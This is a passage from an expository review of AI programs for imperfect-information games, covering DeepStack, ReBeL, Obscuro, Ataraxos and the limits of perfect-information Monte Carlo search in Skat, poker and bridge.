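Another way to save memory is to compute a strategy only for the situations that arise. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) did this for no-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes. Each time the program has to act, it recomputes its strategy for the rest of the hand. It needs to store only two lists: the probability of each hand it could have, given its play so far, and the payoff the opponent could expect with each possible hand.

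DeepStack looks a few actions ahead and then uses a neural network to estimate the value of every hand each player might have. The network's inputs are both players' ranges, the pot and the cards on the table. In a study of 44,000 hands, DeepStack beat professional players by a statistically significant margin.

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain why beliefs can take the place of positions. If only a referee could see the players' cards, Player 1 in Kuhn's game might announce, "I bet with a king, check with a queen, and bet with a jack one time in three." The referee looks at her card and says "check". Everyone can then work out that she has the queen with probability 0.6 and the jack with probability 0.4.

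The referee's game has no private information, but it is equivalent to the original if the players know each other's strategies. Its positions are shared beliefs, and in a two-player zero-sum game each does have a definite value. The drawback is that these positions are large. If each player has one card from a pack of 52, a position consists of 104 probabilities and the public moves.

Their program, ReBeL, learned these values by playing against itself. It then beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, over 7,500 hands. But its input grows with the number of private situations the players might be in, so the method is impractical for games where the players share little information.

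### Fog of War chess

Fog of War chess is the full-size version of Dark Chess. Players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the enemy king. A million positions can be consistent with what one player knows. To reason about each other's beliefs, the players may have to consider more than 10¹⁸ positions, compared with about 1.6 million combinations of hands in two-player hold'em.

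Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, describe Obscuro, a program they first presented in 2025 that avoids listing these shared beliefs. It keeps every position consistent with what it has seen, about 17,000 on average, and analyses a random sample of a few hundred. It makes three simplifying assumptions:

- It leaves out any position if it knows that the opponent knows that it knows the position is false. Zhang and Sandholm accept that such positions could occasionally matter.
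- When it adds a new position to its analysis, it assumes that the opponent knows that position exactly.
- Where its search stops, it takes values from Stockfish, an ordinary chess program, which evaluates the position as if both players could see the whole board.

Within its search, Obscuro uses a fast form of CFR, so it can bluff. In one game, it captured with an undefended bishop. The opponent could not be sure that recapturing was safe, because a hidden queen might have been defending the bishop. The search looks ahead about 11 moves on average, counting both sides. Beyond that, the visible-board values can still be wrong for the same reasons as PIMC's.

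Obscuro scored 85% over 1,000 games against the previous best program and 97% over 100 games against human players of varying strength. It then beat the top-ranked player 16 games to 4 at a fast time limit usual for this game.

Zhang and Sandholm also tested where the program's strength comes from by replacing Stockfish with a crude formula that counts only pieces and visible squares. The full program scored 82% against this version, which still scored 55% against the previous best program. Both the search and the chess knowledge therefore matter, and a game without a good evaluator for fully visible positions would need another way to estimate their value.

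Mixing matters especially in this game because no cards are dealt, so all the hidden information comes from the players' own moves. An opponent who knew a player's fixed plan could in effect see the whole board. Obscuro therefore takes risks that sometimes lose its king within a few moves, and Zhang and Sandholm think most of these losses are part of the best play. They still limit the randomness, because the calculated frequencies fluctuate during the search and some of the mixing is only noise. Obscuro chooses among at most three moves, and plays its top choice if its prospects seem to have worsened. It scored 70% against a version with looser limits.

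### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, far too many to list as Obscuro does. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, present Ataraxos, which learned the game by playing against itself. It chooses a move in four steps:

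1. A *belief network* suggests possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces, given everything Ataraxos has seen.
2. For each move it is considering, Ataraxos plays the game on for up to 40 moves from these sampled positions. Its trained strategy chooses for both sides.
3. It averages the estimated results for each move.
4. It shifts its trained frequencies slightly towards the better moves, then picks a move at random using the new frequencies.

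The belief network learned from Ataraxos's games against itself, so its predictions may be wrong for a human who arranges and moves pieces differently. Unlike PIMC, Ataraxos continues the game with a strategy trained to play without seeing the hidden state.

Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships, more than any other active player. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games. It cost less than $8,000 to train. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash, an earlier program from DeepMind, cost at least $3 million.

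They also measured what each part of the search contributes, using Elo ratings (a scale of playing strength best known from chess):

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Trained strategy without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search with beliefs suited to an opponent who moves at random | 2148 |
| Search free to move far from the trained strategy | 1733 |

Better beliefs account for more than half of the gain from searching, although the margins of error for the two search versions overlap slightly. The search in the last row relied too much on the simulations. With no limit on how far it could shift, it found moves that worked only against Ataraxos's own way of playing, and Ataraxos played much worse than it did with no search.

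The same design works in other games. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, Ataraxos beat Niemeijer 26 games to 21 without search and 31 to 14 with it. It also set records in Hanabi, where all the players are partners, and beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third.

### More training during the game

Ataraxos adjusts its strategy only once before each move, which limits how much searching can help or hurt. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) let a program continue training on the current situation.

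A coin game shows the risk of assuming that an opponent's strategy is fixed. Two players secretly choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 point from player 2 if both choose heads, 2 points if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads two thirds of the time. If player 1 assumes that player 2 will do this, heads and tails are each worth an average of 2/3 of a point to her, so she may settle on heads every time. But if player 2 expects this, he will choose tails, and player 1 will win nothing.

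One remedy is a *gadget game*, which adds an imaginary choice for the opponent at the start of the search. In each situation he might be in, he can play on or stop and take the payoff he could have got against the program's original strategy. He will play on wherever the new strategy has made him better off, so solving the game steers the program away from such changes. If the program solves the gadget game exactly, its new strategy is no easier to exploit than the old one.

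Earlier programs had to write out the gadget game in full. Kubicek and colleagues train a neural network on sampled play instead, so their method can handle much larger games. A second network generates the hidden states and keeps learning as the strategy changes, whereas Ataraxos's belief network stays fixed during play.

In three small games, extra training made weak strategies harder to exploit. It made the strongest strategies slightly easier to exploit in two of them. Kubicek and colleagues attribute this to noise and too little training time. In a large version of Battleship, a program that trained during play won more than 80% of games against one that had spent the same extra time on general training.

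Ataraxos's single adjustment brought only a small gain in Battleship when tested with networks other than Ataraxos's own. Kubicek and colleagues warn that win rates do not show how exploitable a strategy is. In the large games, a simpler method that took the opponent's past strategy as given often did better than the gadget game, though it has no guarantee against an opponent who plays differently.

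## How much visible-card analysis loses in real games

Programs that use perfect information Monte Carlo (PIMC) have played several card games at expert level despite the method's faults. Long and colleagues looked for an explanation in the games themselves, suspecting that a few measurable properties of a game determine how often strategy fusion leads to a wrong move.

### Artificial games with three settings

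To test this, Long and colleagues generated artificial games small enough to solve. Two players take turns choosing left or right, for eight moves in all, and each sees the other's choices. At the start, chance gives each player one of eight private situations, so there are 64 possible states. Every game ends in a win for one player, worth 1 point, and a loss for the other, worth −1. Three settings control what the games are like:

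- *Leaf correlation* is the probability that the last move makes no difference, because both choices lead to the same payoff. Otherwise, one choice wins and the other loses.
- *Bias* is the probability that player 1 is the winner when the last move makes no difference.
- The *disambiguation factor* measures how quickly players learn what is hidden. Each time a player moves, each of that player's information sets splits in half with this probability, and the halves may split again. At 0, players never learn anything directly, and at 1, they see everything at once.

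Long and colleagues generated 10,000 games for each combination of settings. PIMC played each game twice, once from each side, against an equilibrium strategy computed with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). A player that moved at random provided a baseline.

PIMC did worst when leaf correlation was low. If the last move can always decide the game, PIMC scores the earlier moves almost equally, because it assumes the last one will be played correctly. This is the same mistake it made with line C, repeated at every turn. Bias mattered less, though PIMC did slightly better when bias was extreme.

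PIMC lost most at middling values of the disambiguation factor. It lost little at low values, but so did the random player, because luck decides much of a game in which players learn little. As the factor rose, the random player lost far more than PIMC, which played almost perfectly near 1. Between 0.7 and 0.9, low correlation even helped PIMC, because players learned the hidden facts while the outcome was still undecided.

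*Search, Inference and Opponent Modelling in an Expert-Caliber Skat Player* (Long, 2011), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, plots the losses. In the plotted settings, PIMC lost at most about 0.2 points a game, equivalent to winning 40% of games instead of 50%. The random player lost up to about 0.9 points a game.

### Skat and Hearts

Long and colleagues then measured the same properties in real games. Skat is a German trick-taking game with 32 cards, in which one player, the soloist, plays against two others. For each of Skat's three types of contract, the researchers played out 10,000 deals with random moves and examined the choices near the end. They did the same with 3,000 deals of Hearts.

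In both games, leaf correlation was between 0.8 and nearly 1, and the disambiguation factor was about 0.6. By the last few cards, the result is usually settled, and each card played has ruled out many layouts. In artificial games with these values, PIMC lost to the equilibrium player by an average of about 0.1 points a game, winning 45% of the time. It scored about 0.4 points more than the random player. These figures are predictions for Skat, not measurements of PIMC playing it. Random moves may also lead to different endings from those good players reach.

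The endings of real Skat games allow a more direct test. In about 15% of games, the result is still open with three tricks left. Long and colleagues solved 3,000 such endings with CFR and found that PIMC's mistakes lose it 0.42 tournament points per deal. Averaged over all deals, including those already decided, the loss is 0.063 points, or 11.3 points over a tournament of 180 deals. The standard deviation of a player's score in such a tournament is 778 points.

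CFR does not guarantee an equilibrium in a game with three players, though it often seems to find one in endings this small. The test also leaves out the first seven tricks. Long estimates that if PIMC lost 0.42 points on every full deal, the total would be about 15 points per 36 deals, but calls this "a big assumption". That would be only a tenth of the standard deviation over a whole tournament.

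Long's Skat program, Kermit, uses PIMC for card play. By June 2011, it had played over 354,000 games online, averaging 937 points per 36 deals. Against two members of a Canadian team that had won world championships, it averaged 876 points to one player's 898 over 408 deals, and 836 to the other's 739 over about 2,300. Neither gap is clearly larger than luck would produce. Kermit's results also reflect its bidding, which it learned from records of human games, so they don't measure PIMC alone.

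### When an opponent studies the program

Kuhn's three-card poker is at the other extreme. Its disambiguation factor is 0, because no card appears until the betting is over, and its leaf correlation and bias are both 0.5. Long and colleagues expected PIMC to do badly there. They measured its average winnings, in chips per hand, against an equilibrium opponent and against one that had worked out the best reply to its strategy:

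| Player | Against an equilibrium opponent | Against a best reply |
|---|---|---|
| PIMC, moving first | −0.056 | −0.083 |
| PIMC, moving second | 0.056 | −0.166 |
| Random, moving first | −0.161 | −0.417 |
| Random, moving second | −0.130 | −0.500 |

PIMC earned exactly as much against the equilibrium opponent as an equilibrium player would. Such an opponent bluffs and calls just often enough that the options in a close decision have the same average payoff, so PIMC loses nothing as long as it avoids plain mistakes, such as calling with a jack.

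When PIMC moves second with a queen and faces a bet, it treats a jack and a king as equally likely. Calling then averages 0 and folding loses 1, so it always calls. It also never bluffs with a jack. The opponent's best reply is to bet every king and never bluff, which wins a sixth of a chip per hand from PIMC, when the second player should be winning an eighteenth.

The three properties therefore predicted the wrong result against the equilibrium opponent, where PIMC lost nothing. PIMC was vulnerable to an opponent who adapts, and the artificial games did not include one. Long and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that PIMC could do substantially worse against a player who targets its mistakes. They also note that their real games lie at the extremes of the three properties. Because the properties vary from hand to hand in Skat, Long and colleagues suggest that a program might choose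 its method after seeing its cards.

### GIB beside human experts

Ginsberg's bridge program GIB provides some of the earliest evidence that PIMC can compete with experts. At the 1998 world championships in France, it joined a field of 34 leading players for a contest of twelve specially composed declarer problems. Ginsberg reports that it led at the halfway point and finished twelfth. The humans had 90 minutes per deal, while GIB took about ten. Earlier tests had shown that more time would help it little, if at all.

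Ginsberg cautions that the scoring slightly favoured GIB, because slow players lost points. The winner made one more mistake than the runner-up but played faster. Twelve deals are also too few to place a player precisely.

Ginsberg also compared GIB with human experts over many more deals. He used records of world and national championships to count how often a declarer's lead to each trick turned a contract that could be made double dummy into one that could not. These errors became rarer as the deal went on. GIB's errors followed a similar curve in a large sample of games against itself, and its defence also resembled that of human experts.

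This measure also slightly favours GIB, because it gives human declarers no credit for setting the defenders problems. It counts a well-judged finesse as a mistake whenever it loses, so it can't show how often a player chose the wrong line given the cards they could see.

### What happens at the table

Some much larger studies compare the tricks declarers actually won with the double-dummy result. Pavlicek examined 79,942 contracts from major team championships, played between experts. Declarers won 9.28 tricks on average, against 9.21 double dummy. The table shows how often they made their contracts. The last column covers the 77,406 deals with a recorded opening lead, and assumes perfect play only after that lead.

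| Contract | Made at the table | Made double dummy | Made double dummy after the real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contracts | 64.4% | 62.0% | 67.8% |
| 7 tricks, no trumps | 67.7% | 60.5% | 68.7% |
| 9 tricks, no trumps | 69.8% | 65.6% | 73.3% |
| 12 tricks | 66.7% | 68.0% | 73.7% |
| 13 tricks | 64.3% | 70.3% | 72.1% |

The close overall agreement comes from two larger effects that nearly cancel. The opening leader sees only 13 cards, and a defender who could see all 52 would often find a better lead. Replacing the perfect lead with the real one raises declarer's double-dummy average from 9.21 tricks to 9.44. After the lead, declarers win 0.16 of a trick less than they would if both sides saw every card and played perfectly. Some of that shortfall comes from hidden cards and some from ordinary mistakes, and the figures do not separate them.

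The balance depends on the contract. In *Evaluation of hand play Dummy dummy vs actual tricks taken* (2014), an online discussion among bridge players, one participant explains that the lead often decides low contracts without trumps, while in contracts for 12 or 13 tricks the defenders have fewer chances to go wrong than declarer. For instance, declarer may have to guess which way to finesse. This fits the earlier example of PIMC being too optimistic about a contract for all 13 tricks.

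Less expert players' results also agree closely with double-dummy analysis on average. *One for the math nerds DD, SD and variances* (2011), another online discussion, quotes a study by Peter Cheung of 383,000 deals from the bridge site OKBridge. Declarers there won 9.21 tricks on average, compared with 9.11 under double-dummy analysis. Cheung concluded that double-dummy analysis is very accurate, but one participant objected that similar averages only show that the errors balance out.

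That objection matters for PIMC because a program choosing a card has to compare two plays on the same deal. If it overestimates one play by more than the other, it may choose the wrong card, and a good average over thousands of other deals won't correct that choice. Errors matter less when estimating how many tricks a type of hand will usually win, because they can cancel over many deals. *Construction and Elicitation of a Black Box Model* (2020) uses double-dummy results in this way to decide which bids are best, and calls them unrealistic but a good estimate of the real distribution of tricks.

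*Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which drew on about a million expert games, found that how the opponents' cards are divided has little effect on double-dummy results. Seeing those cards can still be valuable. When declarer can finesse either opponent for a queen, the double-dummy result is the same whichever opponent holds it, but seeing the queen can double declarer's chance of success.

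### Why declarers can beat the double-dummy result

Declarer's expected result at the table can exceed the double-dummy result, because seeing all the cards helps the defenders too, and may help them more.

Long gives an example from the end of a Skat hand without trumps. The soloist has the ace of diamonds, the ten of clubs and the ten of spades. She must put one card aside, face down, and then win both remaining tricks. She puts aside one of the tens and leads the ace of diamonds. A defender who has the ace of clubs and the ace of spades must play one of them and wants to keep the one that beats her remaining ten. He doesn't know which ten she kept, so she wins half the time. If he could see the cards, he would always keep the right ace and she would lose.

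PIMC gives every lead a score of zero here, so it may lead the ten and lose for certain. A tie-breaking rule that maximises the points on the cards won can help in this case, but Long shows that it can do harm in another. In that example, the soloist has the ace of clubs and two low spades, and again puts one card aside. The defender on lead has the tens of clubs and hearts, and his partner has the aces of hearts and diamonds. If the soloist keeps the ace of clubs and a spade, she wins both tricks if the defender leads his club. He may well do so, because he can't see which aces his partner has.

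A program that samples many layouts will keep the ace of clubs, because in some of them the defenders cannot stop it winning. But if the program works out exactly where the cards are, every discard seems to lose, because a defender who could see everything would lead the heart. The tie-breaking rule then makes the program put the ace aside to save its points, which gives up its 50% chance. The program plays worse with accurate information, but this does not contradict Good's theorem, because the program miscalculates its expected payoffs by assuming that the defenders know the layout too.

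Defenders can also exploit what declarer can't see. In *Better than Double Dummy*, Cohen praises Sjoert Brink's defence in a semifinal of the 2022 world championships against a contract that declarer could always have made with the cards visible.

### The 2022 match against champions

In March 2022, the French company NukkAI tested a bridge program called NooK against eight world champions in Paris. The champions played 800 deals, in 80 sets of ten, as declarer against two robot defenders, and NooK then played against the same robots (Brogan, *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*). NooK did better than the champions in 67 of the 80 sets, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Beats Eight World Champions at Bridge*.

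There was no bidding, and NooK never played directly against the champions. Vanian (2022) quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown's objection, in *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games*, that adaptable humans are much harder to play with than a fixed program. The robot opponents had won computer championships but were far below expert standard, so part of the skill was exploiting their weak defence.

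The match also doesn't help much in judging PIMC. NukkAI's researchers had published a variant of Monte Carlo search, but *Bridge to Explainable AI* reports that they did not reveal how NooK itself worked. NooK's margin could have come from correcting strategy fusion, better inferences about the hidden cards or a better model of the robots.

### New measurements in 2026

Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, measured Long and colleagues' three properties in Legends of Code and Magic, a game in which players build decks and then battle with the cards they draw. At the start of a battle, about 2¹⁰¹ hidden states are possible, too many for a method that lists them all. The reigning champion program, ByteRL, does not search during play.

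Rubin found high correlation, a bias near 0.5 and strong disambiguation, which suggested that PIMC's faults would do little damage. But Rubin measured correlation by playing out two hidden states that a player can't tell apart and checking whether the same side wins. In the original measure, Long and colleagues checked whether the last move matters, and deliberately left out how similar the states within an information set are.

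Rubin's program tests complete plans for its turn against sampled states, simulates the opponent's reply and averages the results. It beat ByteRL in 51.35% of 10,000 games in which both sides had identical decks. Without the search, it won 26.8%. In separate tests, its win rate rose from 50.5% when it treated all possible opposing decks as equally likely to 59.6% when it was given the opponent's exact deck list.

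Rubin describes the method as essentially PIMC, but it avoids some of PIMC's worst assumptions. It uses the same plan for the whole turn in every sampled state, and it evaluates the final positions with a neural network that sees only the program's own cards. The result is therefore good evidence for searching sampled states, but weaker evidence that solving them with every card visible would work as well.

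The study also tested opponents trained specifically to beat the program. They won about 90% of games against ByteRL, but only 62% and 69% against two versions with search. Each figure comes from a single training run, and both search versions knew the opponent's deck. Rubin did not run this test on the version that played the 10,000 games, and expects it to be easier to exploit.

Kowalski, Ciężkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation for Ensemble Determinization MCTS*, compared two ways of searching in three modern tabletop games. One program samples several states, searches each separately and adds up the scores. Its opponent keeps a single tree for all the states it samples, so it cannot plan a different move for each one. Both had 250,000 simulations per turn. The table shows the first program's results:

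| States sampled | Jaipur | Lost Cities | Splendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.6% | 40.9% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 50.1% | 63.9% |
| 10 | 50.5% | 49.6% | 60.4% |
| 25 | 48.9% | 45.1% | 52.3% |

With five states, separate searches won more often than the single tree in Jaipur and Splendor and did equally well in Lost Cities, even though they are prone to strategy fusion. With 25 states, each search got too few simulations. The single tree groups positions only by the moves that led to them, so it can't plan different replies to different cards that the player will see drawn. The comparison therefore shows that strategy fusion can do less harm than switching to this single tree, but not how much harm it does compared with perfect play.

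Splendor, where separate searches did best, hides very little apart from the order of the cards still to come. Games between Skat and poker would be a better test of Long and colleagues' predictions. Some might be among the 21 traditional card games in *Valet* (Goadrich, Morenville and Piette, 2026), which differ in how they hide and reveal information. *Valet* describes the rules in a common language, so researchers can run the same program on every game, and reports how many moves each game offers and how long it lasts under random play.
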